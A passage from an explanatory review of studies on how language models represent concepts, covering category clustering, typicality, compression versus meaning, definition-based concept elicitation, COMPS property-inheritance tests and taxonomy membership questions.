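To test category boundaries, the researchers used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the items into as many clusters as there were human categories, based only on the models' numerical representations of the items. They scored the match with adjusted mutual information, which measures how much knowing an item's cluster helps predict its human category. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and near 0 means no better than chance. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters,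 scored 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times larger.

Shani and colleagues report an average of about 0.45 for the fixed starting lists, but the detailed results in their appendix are much lower, at 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large and below 0.04 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The evidence for human-like categories is therefore stronger for the hidden states than for the starting lists.

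The models did worse on typicality, the degree to which something seems a good example of its category. A robin, for instance, seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does. Typicality also affects how quickly people answer, so they confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that an ostrich is. Prototype theory explains these differences by how many common bird features each species has.

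Shani and colleagues measured how closely each item's list of numbers pointed in the same direction as the list for its category, such as "robin" and "bird". They ranked the items by this closeness and compared the ranking with people's typicality rankings, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Llama 3.1 70B's starting lists scored between 0.12 and 0.16 on the three datasets. Word2Vec, a 2013 program that gives each word one fixed list based on the words around it, scored between 0.35 and 0.44. The layers that separated categories best usually matched people's typicality rankings less well than the starting lists did.

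From these results, Shani and colleagues infer that models have flatter associations between items and categories than people do. But Word2Vec scored higher than Llama even though it cannot answer a question about birds, so it is hard to see the test as a measure of knowledge about birds. Word2Vec's list of numbers for a word is its final output, while Llama's starting lists are input for dozens of layers. Llama also splits many of the test items into fragments, whose lists the researchers had to average. Shani and colleagues found no relation between how models split words and how they scored, so the splitting alone probably does not explain the gap.

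### Compression against meaning

Any system of categories involves a compromise. One category for everything would be simple but would lump robins with hammers, while a separate category for each item would preserve every difference and group nothing. Shani and colleagues measure the compromise with a single score, where lower is better:

L = I(X; C) + β · (1/|X|) Σ_c Σ_{i in c} ‖eᵢ − ē_c‖²

X is the set of items, |X| is the number of items, and C is the way they divide into categories. The first term, I(X; C), is complexity, the number of bits of information that an item's category gives about which item it is:

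I(X; C) = log₂|X| − (1/|X|) Σ_c n_c log₂ n_c

Here n_c is the number of items in category c. Complexity is zero when all items are in one category, because knowing the category does not narrow down the item. It reaches its maximum, log₂|X|, when each item has its own category.

The second term, distortion, measures how spread out the items are within their categories. The list of numbers for item i is eᵢ, and ē_c is the average of the lists in its category. Distortion is the squared distance between the two, averaged over all items. The weight β sets how much distortion matters relative to complexity, and Shani and colleagues set it to 1.

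Suppose a robin, a sparrow, a hammer and a saw lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 10 and 11. A single category has a complexity of 0 and a distortion of 25.25, so L is 25.25. Four separate categories have a complexity of 2 bits and no distortion, so L is 2. Two categories, birds and tools, have a complexity of 1 bit and a distortion of 0.25, the square of each item's distance of 0.5 from its category's average. L is then 1.25, the best of the three.

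K-means clusters of the models' embeddings always had a lower L than people's categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep less efficient categories that preserve nuance and allow flexible reasoning.

This conclusion is much stronger than the comparison supports, because k-means works by minimising the distortion in the second term. People's categories don't come with lists of numbers, so researchers have to calculate the distortion of those categories from a model's numbers. The test therefore compares clusters fitted to a model's space with categories that developed for other purposes. In the example, a person who grouped the items by colour would probably score worse than k-means, but only because the positions on the line do not represent colour. The same objection would apply to comparing two people if one person's categories were scored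 using the other's distances.

L is also a poor measure of what a model can do. Across 13 models, Shani and colleagues found no significant relation between L and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Gemma 2 9B had a much worse L than Llama 3.1 8B (2.47 compared with 1.32) but answered more of the MMLU questions correctly (72% compared with 68%).

Other research suggests that human categories are efficient. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) found that the colour vocabularies of the languages they studied come close to the best possible compromise between being simple and accurately conveying what people perceive. Unlike L, their measure bases accuracy on human perception.

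Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, found that some language models can develop human-like categories through the same principle of efficiency, while others end up with simpler systems. So a preference for compression does not necessarily make a model's categories less like human ones.

### Concepts elicited from definitions

A single word is a poor way to pick out a concept because it can have several meanings. "Bat" names both an animal and a piece of sports equipment, and a model's hidden state for the word may mix the two. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead gave models a definition and had them supply the word. The prompt contained several definitions, each followed by an arrow and the right word, and ended with a new definition and an arrow. After "a round, glowing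 object that hangs in the night sky", for example, the model should produce "moon". The researchers used the hidden state at the final arrow, just before the model produced the word, as the representation of the concept.

The main model was Llama 3 70B, which was trained only to predict text, not to act as a chatbot. On everyday objects from THINGS, a collection of 1,854 objects, it gave the right word 80% of the time after one example and 89% after 24.

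Xu and colleagues also checked whether the model was only matching definitions to words. They included the test definition among the examples but paired it with a wrong word. When this was the only example, the model copied the wrong word. As the researchers added correct examples of other concepts, the model increasingly gave the right word, even though the false pairing was still in the prompt. The model was therefore not simply copying the nearest match. It could still have learned the correct pairing from a dictionary in its training text, so the result does not rule out memorisation.

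The distances between concepts became stable as the model saw more examples. Xu and colleagues compared the structure at earlier points with the structure after 120 examples, and found a correlation of 0.80 after one example and 0.97 after 24. This makes it less likely that a model reorganises its concepts whenever the context changes, although the researchers varied only the examples, not the task.

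They then used these distances to predict human judgements:

- **Similarity.** SimLex-999 is a set of word pairs that people rated for similarity, as opposed to association. Coffee and cups, for instance, go together without being alike. The model's distances had a correlation of 0.78 with the ratings, against 0.46 for FastText, a program that gives each word a fixed list of numbers much as Word2Vec does.
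- **Odd one out.** People had looked at pictures of three objects and picked the one least like the others. The model's distances predicted 52% of the choices and FastText's 43%. Guessing would give 33%, and because people disagree with one another, no method could be expected to exceed about 68%.
- **Categories.** Xu and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each of 23 categories and assigned every object to the nearest average, leaving the object itself out of the calculation. This put 91% of 962 objects in the right category. Comparing each object with individual members of the categories worked about as well, so the result fits both prototype and exemplar theory.
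- **Ratings of features.** People had rated, for example, how large or dangerous various animals are. The researchers drew a line in the model's space between two extremes, such as an ant and a whale for size, and read off where other animals fell. The median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82 across 52 combinations of category and feature.

The SimLex result matters most for the dispute about surface associations. If the model's distances reflected only which words occur together, coffee and cups should be close together, and the correlation with people's ratings should be lower. The category result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a definition usually names the parent category, such as primates for monkeys. The model could therefore often get the category from the prompt, while FastText was given only the word.

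Xu and colleagues also tried to predict brain activity. Three people had viewed thousands of pictures of 720 objects while in a brain scanner. For each small region of the brain, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicted the region's activity from the model's hidden state for an object, then tested the formula on objects they had left out. The predictions worked across much of the visual system, especially in areas that respond to categories such as faces, bodies and places. The hidden states explained considerably more of the activity than FastText did. In early visual areas, however, they explained less than a structure built from people's similarity judgements.

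A model that learned only from text therefore contains some of the information that the brain uses when people see objects. The model and the brain may store it differently, since a linear formula can link quite different systems if both distinguish, say, animals from tools. The model's largest gaps were in colour, then texture and shape, which text describes poorly.

### Why the results differ

Both recent studies tested Llama 3 70B, so the choice of model cannot explain the whole disagreement between them. Shani and colleagues found that the model's correlation with people's typicality ratings never exceeded about 0.16. Xu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between the same model's distances and people's similarity ratings.

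The way the researchers obtained the representations is a more likely reason. When Llama processes "robin" in "This is a robin.", it has to predict a full stop next, and information about robins does little to help with that. At the arrow after a definition, it has to predict the concept's name, so its hidden state must distinguish a robin from a thrush. The definition also gives the model information that the bare word does not. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not use these representations when it writes ordinary text. Their method shows what structure a model can form with a helpful prompt, while Shani and colleagues' method comes closer to measuring what it forms without one.

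The tests also differed in difficulty. Both studies found categories such as animals and food, but one used k-means to group the objects without labels, whereas Xu and colleagues placed each object using the labels of all the others. Typicality requires finer distinctions within a category. Xu and colleagues did not test it, and their best evidence for fine structure, the ratings of size and danger, came from prompts that mentioned the feature being rated. A model could represent exactly how a penguin differs from a robin in size, flight and habitat without combining these differences into a single measure of how typical each bird is.

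### Newer models

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated the tests of category boundaries and typicality, mainly on the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a set of active features drawn from thousands. Although researchers can often interpret these features individually, the overlap between two words' features matched human category boundaries slightly less well than raw hidden states did, and it was essentially unrelated to human judgements of typicality. The failure on typicality therefore appears with both ways of measuring closeness, although results from a model with 270 million parameters are weak evidence about large ones.

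Studdiford and colleagues, some of whom worked on the study of tools and reptiles, used triads again on a much larger scale. They asked 77 open models 35,000 questions each about 128 objects and compared the results with a structure built from 4.7 million human judgements of pictures. Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the best predictor of how closely a model matched people. Training on images did not help, and it was associated with a lower score after accounting for other differences between the models. This counts against the idea that models would group things as people do if they could see, but the sample contained few models trained on images.

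A revised version of the study also includes GPT-5.4, whose structure was less like people's than those of several open models that scored much lower on tests of ability. FastText's structure was notably similar to people's. But among the open models, similarity to people tended to rise with ability. Its correlation with scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, was 0.74.

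Asking a model about typicality avoids the problem of choosing a layer. *Hey, guess what* (2026) compared people's and models' judgments of which events are typical in a given situation, rather than which members are typical of a category. Of 28 combinations of model and prompt, only GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning scored above 0.4 on both sets of questions (0.43 and 0.51), where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. So even strong models that reason before answering may differ from people in what they judge typical, at least for events.

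### Whether concepts have to resemble human ones

The definition of a concept that Reilly and colleagues' group endorsed does not require a system to judge similarity as people do, though much of this research treats a difference from people as a defect in a model's concepts. Xu and colleagues note that people born blind learn about colour largely by inference, and that what they know about it differs markedly from what sighted people know. A blind person may give colour less weight when grouping fruit and still have the concept of a banana.

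Similarity to people on triads does not measure conceptual ability, and ranking models by it would place FastText far too high. FastText matches people closely on triads, but it has only one fixed list of numbers per word and cannot infer anything from the fact that a wug is an ape. GPT-5.4 can make such inferences, although it matches people less closely.

Typicality is an especially doubtful requirement. A penguin is as much a bird as a robin is, so a model that placed both equally close to "bird" would have the taxonomy right. Typicality is useful for guesses, such as whether an unfamiliar bird can fly, but a model could base the same guess on how common flight is among birds, without placing robins any closer to "bird" than penguins.

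Consistency across tasks is a better test of whether a model has concepts than agreement with people, because it compares the model with itself. If a model grouped animals by habitat instead of ancestry in every task, that would suggest it had stable concepts that differed from ours.

Some unusual groupings would still count against a model. If a model grouped penguins with fish because both swim, and then inferred that penguins have gills, it would be wrong about what kind of animal a penguin is. The same grouping would be harmless if the model still inferred that penguins have feathers and lay eggs on land. The distances between penguins, fish and robins could be identical in both models, in which case only their inferences about gills and feathers would distinguish them.

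## Sentence tests of near neighbours and inherited properties

Researchers can test inferences about gills and feathers with minimal pairs, such as those in Misra and colleagues' COMPS collection. COMPS has three stages, and each later stage rules out a shortcut that could have led to the right answer in the previous one.

### The three stages of COMPS

The first stage compares two ordinary statements, such as "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly". Because both animals are birds, a model cannot pass just by distinguishing animals from furniture, but it could pass by having memorised sentences about robins flying. The second stage rules out memorisation by using an invented word, "wug", for either a robin or a penguin. The third adds a distractor to also rule out surface association. After "A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin. Therefore, a", the model should give "can fly" a higher probability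 after "wug" than after "dax". In half of the items the distractor comes between the relevant sentence and the conclusion, as it does here, and in the other half it comes first.

The table shows how the answer from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, changed from stage to stage for the property "has hooves". Scores are log-probabilities, so the option with the higher (less negative) score is the model's answer.

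| Stage | Text before "has hooves" | Score for the horse | Score for the dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base pair | A horse / A dog | −3.83 | −4.96 |
| Invented animal | A fep is a horse / a dog. Therefore, a fep | −2.15 | −3.39 |
| Distractor before | A wug is a dog. A fep is a horse. Therefore, a fep / a wug | −2.92 | −2.90 |
| Distractor in between | A fep is a horse. A wug is a dog. Therefore, a fep / a wug | −3.62 | −3.09 |

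GPT-J scored the horse clearly higher for having hooves in the first two stages. The scores were almost equal when the distractor came first, and the dog scored higher when the distractor came in between.

### Choosing the wrong answer

An item's difficulty depends on the wrong answer, and Misra and colleagues paired each right answer with four wrong ones. For the property "has striped patterns", the right answer is zebra, and the wrong answers are horse, deer, giraffe and bat.

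They chose the horse by taxonomy. The measure compares the depth of two animals in WordNet's tree with the depth of the nearest category that contains both:

similarity = 2 × depth(shared category) / [depth(zebra) + depth(horse)]

Two animals at level 10 that share a category at level 9 would score 18/20, or 0.9. The zebra and the horse score 0.88.

They chose the deer by shared properties, dividing the number of properties that both animals have by the number that at least one of them has. If two animals shared six properties and each had two more of its own, the score would be 6/10. The zebra and the deer score 0.63. They chose the giraffe by word co-occurrence, using GloVe, a program similar to Word2Vec, which gives "zebra" and "giraffe" a similarity of 0.75. Both the deer and the giraffe were the most similar concepts, by their respective measures, that lacked the property. The bat was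 chosen at random.

The models did about equally badly with all three kinds of similar concept. If they had relied mainly on co-occurrence, they should have done worst with wrong answers like the giraffe. This is only weak evidence against reliance on co-occurrence, because horses, deer and giraffes all resemble zebras in several ways at once.

Misra and colleagues repeated this procedure for 3,645 properties and 521 concepts, which produced 49,280 pairs. Some of the properties are categories, such as "is a mammal", for which one pair compares a walrus with a shark. The test therefore covers hierarchy as well as distinguishing features. The stages with invented words use only the 152 animals, with about 13,900 pairs per stage.

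### Results for the first models

Misra and colleagues tested 22 models with between 11 million and 6 billion parameters, all of them old and very small by today's standards. Even the weakest was right 71% of the time when the wrong answer was chosen at random. When the wrong answer was similar to the right one, the highest score was GPT-J's 76%.

A stricter score counts a model as right about a concept and a property only if it beats all four wrong answers. Guessing would do this 6.25% of the time (0.5⁴), and GPT-J, again the best model, did it 53% of the time. If its successes against the three similar concepts had been independent, the figure could not have exceeded 44% (0.76³). Its errors were therefore clustered, and it seems to have encoded some properties well enough to beat every wrong answer, but others poorly.

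On the animal items, the models averaged 67.1% accuracy on base pairs and 68.9% when the subject was an invented animal, such as a wug. Memorised sentences about real animals such as robins therefore cannot explain most of the successes. Accuracy fell to 59.2% when a distractor came before the relevant sentence, and to 47.2%, about the level of guessing, when it came between that sentence and the conclusion.

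A distractor in between hurt the larger left-to-right models most. On items whose base pair it had passed, GPT-J was right only about 24% of the time. Choosing between the two animals at random would give about 50%, so GPT-J must have systematically preferred the animal introduced last. Models such as BERT, which use the text on both sides of a word, did not show this pattern.

Larger models also had this problem. On a sample of 1,200 pairs per stage, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters scored about 90% with an invented animal but below 50% with a distractor in between. Versions with further training on code and human feedback did no better overall.

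Misra and colleagues also tested whether the wording explained their results. When they replaced "wug" and "dax" with random strings of letters, the models kept the same preference in 80% of pairs on average. Changing "is a robin" to "is a type of robin" left 90% of preferences unchanged.

### Passing the harder item after failing the easier one

A model can fail the base pair and still pass the items built on it. For example, it may assign "can fly" a higher probability after "A penguin" than after "A robin", but then correctly assign it a higher probability for a wug that is a robin than for a wug that is a penguin. It cannot have reached the correct answer by applying knowledge that robins fly to the wug, because its answer to the base pair shows no such knowledge.

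Misra and colleagues found many such cases. The table shows how often the models passed each harder stage, first across all items and then across only the items whose base pair they had failed. The last column is estimated from the other averages.

| Stage | All items | Base pair failed | Base pair passed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 68.9% | 41.3% | 82% |
| Distractor before | 59.2% | 55.6% | 61% |
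| Distractor in between | 47.2% | 42.8% | 49% |

Misra and colleagues take these passes as a sign that the models used shallow shortcuts. But some such passes are unavoidable, because random guessing will produce a pass on half of the items.

The difference between the last two columns is more informative. With one invented animal, the models did far better on properties they had got right in the base pair, so they were applying some of what they knew about the familiar animal to the wug. With a distractor in between, their accuracy hardly depended on whether they had got the base pair right, so the knowledge they still had barely influenced their answers.

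Misra and colleagues acknowledge two limits of this result. First, the models received no instructions or examples, whereas people in an experiment are told what to do. A language model learns to imitate many different writers, so a bare prompt about wugs may not make clear what kind of text should follow. Second, nobody had tested people on the same items, and people reading quickly about a wug and a dax might confuse them too.

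### Adding examples to the prompt

Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024) addressed the first limit in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*. They gave 12 models (1.5 to 13 billion parameters) instructions and up to six solved examples before each distractor item.

If the property always belongs to the first animal in the examples, a model might learn to choose the first animal regardless of what it is. The researchers therefore tested each set of examples on two kinds of item, one where this shortcut gave the right answer and one where it gave the wrong answer. The examples and the test items shared no animals, properties or invented words.

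Without examples, the models trained only to predict text again averaged about 50%, even with instructions. With examples, they improved steadily until they did about as well as on the base pairs. They mostly improved on both kinds of item, so they had not just learned to favour a position. Much of the earlier failure therefore probably came from not recognising the task.

The researchers then turned the same items into questions. After reading "A wug is a beaver. A dax is a gorilla", the model had to say which one has a flat tail. In this version, several older models chose the animal in the same position as the answers in the examples, and did badly whenever that position was wrong. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B sometimes showed the same bias but stayed well above chance. Four instruction-tuned models were above chance in both versions, although one of them, OLMo-7B-Instruct, tended to choose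 the first animal even when the answer in every example was the second.

If a model applies its knowledge of beavers to a wug in one format but not in another, it has the knowledge but has difficulty connecting it to the right invented name. None of these distractor experiments included a current leading model. Such a model would very probably pass, given how much examples and instruction tuning helped models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

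### Other languages and other measures

*XCOMPS* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extended the base pairs to 17 languages. Experts translated the concepts and properties into German and Chinese, GPT-4o translated them into the other languages, and speakers of each language corrected the results. Including German and Chinese helped with ambiguous words such as "bat", because the German "Schläger" can mean the sports equipment but not the animal.

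In one set of items, the right answer is that a toaster heats food, and the wrong ones replace the toaster with a coffee maker, a refrigerator, a kettle or a wren. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did well when the wrong answer was something unrelated, such as a wren, and clearly worse when it was another kitchen appliance. It also did worse in languages with less training text, such as Hungarian and Catalan.

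Accuracy should vary less across languages if the model used one concept of a toaster in all of them, though a model could have such a concept and still have trouble accessing it from a Hungarian word. The test sentences may also explain some of the variation. The Spanish example begins "Tostadora se utiliza", without the article that Spanish normally requires. And unlike COMPS, XCOMPS compares the probabilities of whole sentences, so rare nouns can affect the result.

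In an earlier study by the same group, *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method of testing hides what a model has learned. They compared three methods on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: asking the model a question, comparing the probabilities of two sentences, and training a probe to tell true sentences from false ones using the hidden state at the last word.

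The probe needs a safeguard. "A robin can fly" occurs in four pairs, once with each wrong answer, so a probe might see it in training and simply recognise it in the test. The researchers therefore trained a second probe on random numbers, giving each sentence the same random list every time it appeared. Their correction to the first probe's score simplifies to:

corrected score = 2F(1 − r)

Here F is the score with real hidden states and r is the score with random numbers. If r is 0.5, which is chance level, the corrected score equals F. If F is 0.8 and r is 0.6, the corrected score is 0.64.

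Overall, probes scored highest, sentence probabilities came next and questions came last. For syntax, the gap was as wide as 97% for probes against 56.1% for questions. All three methods scored lower on concepts than on grammar. The hidden states distinguished true from false statements about concepts only in later layers. Instruction tuning hardly changed the probes' results.

The researchers call what the probes detect "competence" and what the answers show "performance". "Competence" is a generous term, since a model may contain information that it never uses. Still, the finding means that a wrong answer about penguins is weak evidence that the model lacks relevant information about them.

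### Results from 2026

Several studies from 2026 help explain what the stages of COMPS measure. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) reports on small language models in which the numbers representing each word were initially derived from pictures. These models scored 1.4 points higher than ordinary models of the same kind on the base pairs and 3.7 points higher with an invented animal. With a distractor, the gain was close to zero (0.15 and 0.04 points). Better information about robins and penguins therefore hardly helped the models distinguish the wug from the dax, which suggests that the distractor stage mainly tests a different skill.

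Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, examined 19 saved copies of Pythia-12b from different points in its training. Its accuracy on COMPS levelled off fairly early, well before it understood phrases such as "let alone", while its general knowledge of the world kept improving more gradually. One would expect a model to learn word associations early, but it might also form broad abstractions early, so the timing alone does not show which of the two explains the COMPS results.

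Language models no longer seem to have much trouble with invented words. *DERELAB* (2026) compares seven models on problems that differ only in whether they use real names or pseudowords. Real names helped all seven a little when the categories formed a branching tree, but the difference was not significant. They made no consistent difference when the categories formed a single chain or the task involved rules with exceptions. A model that depended on associations with familiar names should have done much worse with pseudowords.

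Near neighbours remain harder than unrelated things, even for models that take images as input. In a preliminary test, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, showed ten models five pictures of each of 1,222 things and asked, for example, whether a picture of an aardvark contained a cougar. The best model overall, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered correctly for all five pictures 97.5% of the time when the absent object was chosen at random, 92.1% when it belonged to the same category as the pictured thing, and 77.5% when it was something that people judge similar.

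COMPS also leaves out a distinction people make among true properties. Airplanes have wings and carry passengers, but people regard only the wings as part of what it is to be an airplane. *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction* (2026) reports that older models judged such properties by how common they were, and missed the difference once the researchers controlled for frequency. GPT-3.5 did better, and GPT-4 better still. This suggests that larger models learn more from text than how often a property goes with a category.

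### Category membership or similarity

Even when a model correctly extends a property from a category to its members, it may not be using a taxonomy. The psychologist Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, although they agreed that both were birds. If people relied only on category membership, the two inferences would be equally strong. Sloman suggested that people might be comparing how similar the categories are, without consulting a stored taxonomy.

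Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested both explanations on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They asked questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" and compared the probabilities of the two answers:

P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)]

"Daxable" is an invented property, so the model cannot know in advance what is daxable. The researchers used 2,016 pairs in which the second thing belongs to the first category, such as toys and dolls, and another 2,016 in which it does not, half of them similar and half dissimilar. The table shows four answers Gemma 2 9B gave when asked what else is daxable if garden tools are. The similarities come from people's choices of the odd one out.

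| Second thing | A garden tool? | Similarity to garden tools | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shovel | Yes | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Hose | Yes | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Spear | No | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Ham | No | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Neither similarity nor category membership alone explains the model's answers. If only similarity mattered, the spear would come just behind the shovel and ahead of the hose. If only membership mattered, the hose would match the shovel, and the spear would get as firm a "No" as the ham.

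The full results were similar. With these similarity ratings, the models' answers fit the taxonomy 79% to 85% of the time, but their probability of "Yes" also correlated with similarity (0.59 to 0.68). On average, they said yes even to atypical members and no to most outsiders. When the question changed the property (if birds are daxable, do robins have feps?), they correctly said no at least 83% of the time, so they were not just agreeing whenever the two nouns were related.

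### Swapping part of a hidden state

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for where the models compute whether one thing is a kind of another. They used distributed alignment search, which starts from a hypothesis about the steps of the computation. Their hypothesis was that the model first determines whether B is a kind of A, then whether the two properties match, and answers "Yes" only if both are true.

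A single number in a hidden state rarely represents one idea. The method therefore learns a rotation, which gives the hidden state a new set of axes, and searches for a few axes that carry the answer to "Is B a kind of A?" The researchers run the model once on whether an orchid is a kind of bird and once on whether a robin is. They then copy the values on those axes from the robin run into the orchid run, changing nothing else. If they have found the right axes, the answer about orchids should change from no to yes.

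After training on 3,000 questions, the best interventions had the predicted effect in 80% to 85% of new cases. These were at the last part of the second noun, in the middle layers. As a check, the researchers trained the method to produce two irrelevant words, "chart" and "view", in place of "Yes" and "No". It did worse, so it could not force just any output.

Rodriguez and colleagues then tried the same interventions on harder cases: members that are unlike their category (the hose) and non-members that resemble it (the spear). The success rate fell to between 63% and 67%. They conclude that membership and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in the models.

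Part of the fall may simply reflect the models' own mistakes. On the mixed set of questions, the interventions succeeded about as often as the models answered correctly without any intervention. The models make most of their mistakes on the harder cases, and an intervention that copies a model's judgement will copy those mistakes too. With a second measure of similarity, based on how words are used in text, the fall was only three to five points. The experiment is good evidence that similarity affects the judgement of membership, but weaker evidence that the two cannot be separated.

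The researchers also swapped the nouns in each question, because category membership, unlike co-occurrence, runs only one way. The models changed from "Yes" to "No" in only 24% to 49% of cases. The remaining "Yes" answers need not be mistakes, since learning that robins have some property is a reason to suspect that other birds have it too. The hidden states gave clearer evidence. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, an intervention at the second noun that had turned "No" into "Yes" in the original order did so in at most 16% of the reversed cases, so the axes there seem to encode something close to "is a kind of". In the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, the intervention still worked in at least 71% of the reversed cases, as one would expect if the axes encoded only "is related to".

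### What "birds are daxable" implies

Treating robins and penguins differently can also be reasonable. "Birds are daxable" is a generic statement, a claim about a kind that allows exceptions, like "birds fly". Someone who hears it might well be less sure that penguins are daxable than that robins are, even if they know that both are birds. "All birds are daxable" would not justify that difference, because it allows no exceptions.

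In their main experiment, Padmanabhan and colleagues tested models for this difference by repeating a 2002 study. In that study, adults and four-year-old children learned that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" had a new property, then judged whether a particular bear had it. People extended the property most after "all bears", less after "bears" and least after "some bears". Two models that had passed preliminary tests on recognising animals and on the words "all" and "some" showed the same order. Their hidden states for "every bear" were also close to those for "all bears", so the models were grouping the statements by what they imply despite the different wording.

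This partly defends the models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested, since lower confidence about the hose may reflect a sensible reading of "garden tools are daxable". It does not justify the models' responses about the spear, which is not a garden tool on any reading.

### Property induction

Inheritance passes a property down the category hierarchy, from birds to robins. Property induction also extends properties sideways, from robins to sparrows, and upwards, from robins to birds. These inferences are never certain, so it is reasonable to base them partly on similarity. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) uses invented categories to trace how property induction develops during training.

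In *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023) compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, models that are now several years old. They gave both the people and the models pairs of arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles and asked which argument in each pair was stronger. The 792 pairs covered 11 patterns that psychologists described in 1990. For example, an argument from robins to sparrows should seem stronger than one from robins to geese, and an argument from two birds to all birds should seem stronger than one from the same two birds to all animals.

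The same psychologists had proposed a formula that predicts these patterns from similarity. For an argument from a set of categories P to a category c, it is:

strength = α · max sim(p, c) + (1 − α) · average over C of max sim(p, cᵢ)

The first term is the similarity between c and the closest category in P. The second, coverage, measures how well P represents C, the smallest parent category that contains everything in the argument. It is the average similarity between each member cᵢ of C and the category in P closest to that member. The weight α was 0.5 in this study.

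Suppose someone learns that flies have a property and wonders whether bees have it too. If flies and bees have a similarity of 0.7, and flies cover insects with an average of 0.5, the argument that bees have the property has a strength of 0.6. Now suppose that orangutans also have the property. The smallest category that contains all three is animals. If flies and orangutans cover animals with an average of only 0.3, the strength falls to 0.5. The extra fact weakens the argument because it suggests that the property has nothing to do with being an insect.

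GPT-4 matched people on the patterns that depend on similarity, typicality and how general the conclusion is, but not on the pattern with the orangutan. People mostly preferred the argument from flies alone, while GPT-4 consistently preferred the one that added the orangutan, often explaining that more examples make a conclusion stronger. It handled the same pattern fairly well when the conclusion was about a whole category, such as all birds. GPT-3.5 did badly on most patterns, and its answers often depended on the order of the arguments.

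The theory predicts that people will prefer arguments from diverse examples, such as a hippo and a hamster, over arguments from similar ones, such as a hippo and a rhino. People showed no such general preference. Where GPT-4 differed from people on diversity, it was closer to the theory than they were.

Han and colleagues also collected 610 people's ratings of 1,168 single arguments. For conclusions about a particular animal or vehicle, GPT-4 predicted these ratings nearly as well as the formula did using people's own similarity judgements. It did much worse on conclusions about whole categories, and for arguments from one mammal to all mammals its ratings did not correlate with people's. Han and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback had made GPT-4 less likely to go beyond established facts. A chat version of GPT-3.5 answered almost a quarter of such questions by staying neutral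 or saying the matter was hard to determine.

A model can do well on most of these patterns using only information about which things are alike, and similarity structures derived from word statistics already provide much of this. The orangutan is a harder test because the model must detect that the smallest shared category has changed from insects to animals.

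## Questions about category membership and the effect of word frequency

The simplest way to test whether a model has a taxonomy is to ask it questions such as "Is a sandal a type of shoe?" These questions need no invented words, and researchers can generate thousands of them from an existing taxonomy. How much researchers can learn from the answers depends largely on which wrong categories they mix in with the right ones.

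### Distant and close wrong answers

A test of category membership needs wrong categories, because otherwise a model that always answered yes would get full marks. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) used 276 pairs from WordNet, such as cat and animal. To pass that item, a model had to answer yes when asked whether a cat is an animal, and no when asked whether it is a vehicle, a fruit, a tool or a vegetable. Guessing would get all five answers right about 3% of the time. Most of the 14 models, which had 7 to 11 billion parameters, did well.

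Surface association might be enough to pass this test, because texts rarely connect "cat" with "vegetable". "Is a sandal a type of boot?" is harder. Boots and shoes are sibling categories of footwear and, like monkeys and apes, occur in similar texts, so association is little help in telling them apart.

Sun, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models a Good Replacement of Taxonomies?*, wrote questions with easy and hard wrong answers. The easy ones were random categories from the same level as the true parent, and the hard ones were siblings of the true parent, which they call uncles. They tested 18 models on ten taxonomies, from eBay's 595 product categories to a biological database with 2.2 million entries. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

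### Accuracy by domain and depth

The table shows how GPT-4 did on the hard questions, where guessing would give about 50%. The last column, calculated from the other two, leaves out the questions GPT-4 declined to answer.

| Taxonomy | Correct | "I don't know" | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay products | 92% | 0.3% | 92% |
| ICD-10-CM diseases | 92% | 0.1% | 92% |
| Schema.org (general) | 73% | 19% | 91% |
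| NCBI organisms | 65% | 13% | 75% |
| GeoNames geographical terms | 65% | 0.2% | 65% |
| Glottolog languages | 63% | 15% | 74% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that models are reliable in everyday domains and weak in most specialised ones. They suggest that diseases are an exception because people outside medicine also use the ICD codes, for instance in insurance billing. But their accuracy figures count "I don't know" as a failure, so they don't distinguish caution from ignorance. Claude 3 Opus scored only 24% on languages because it declined 71% of the questions, and it was right on about 85% of those it answered. It probably answered the questions it found easiest, so 85% is too high an estimate of what it had learned, but 24% is far too low. When Llama 3 70B had to choose between the true parent and three uncles (the parent's siblings in the hierarchy), it almost stopped declining and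 its average accuracy rose from 69% to 79%, even though guessing would now give only 25%.

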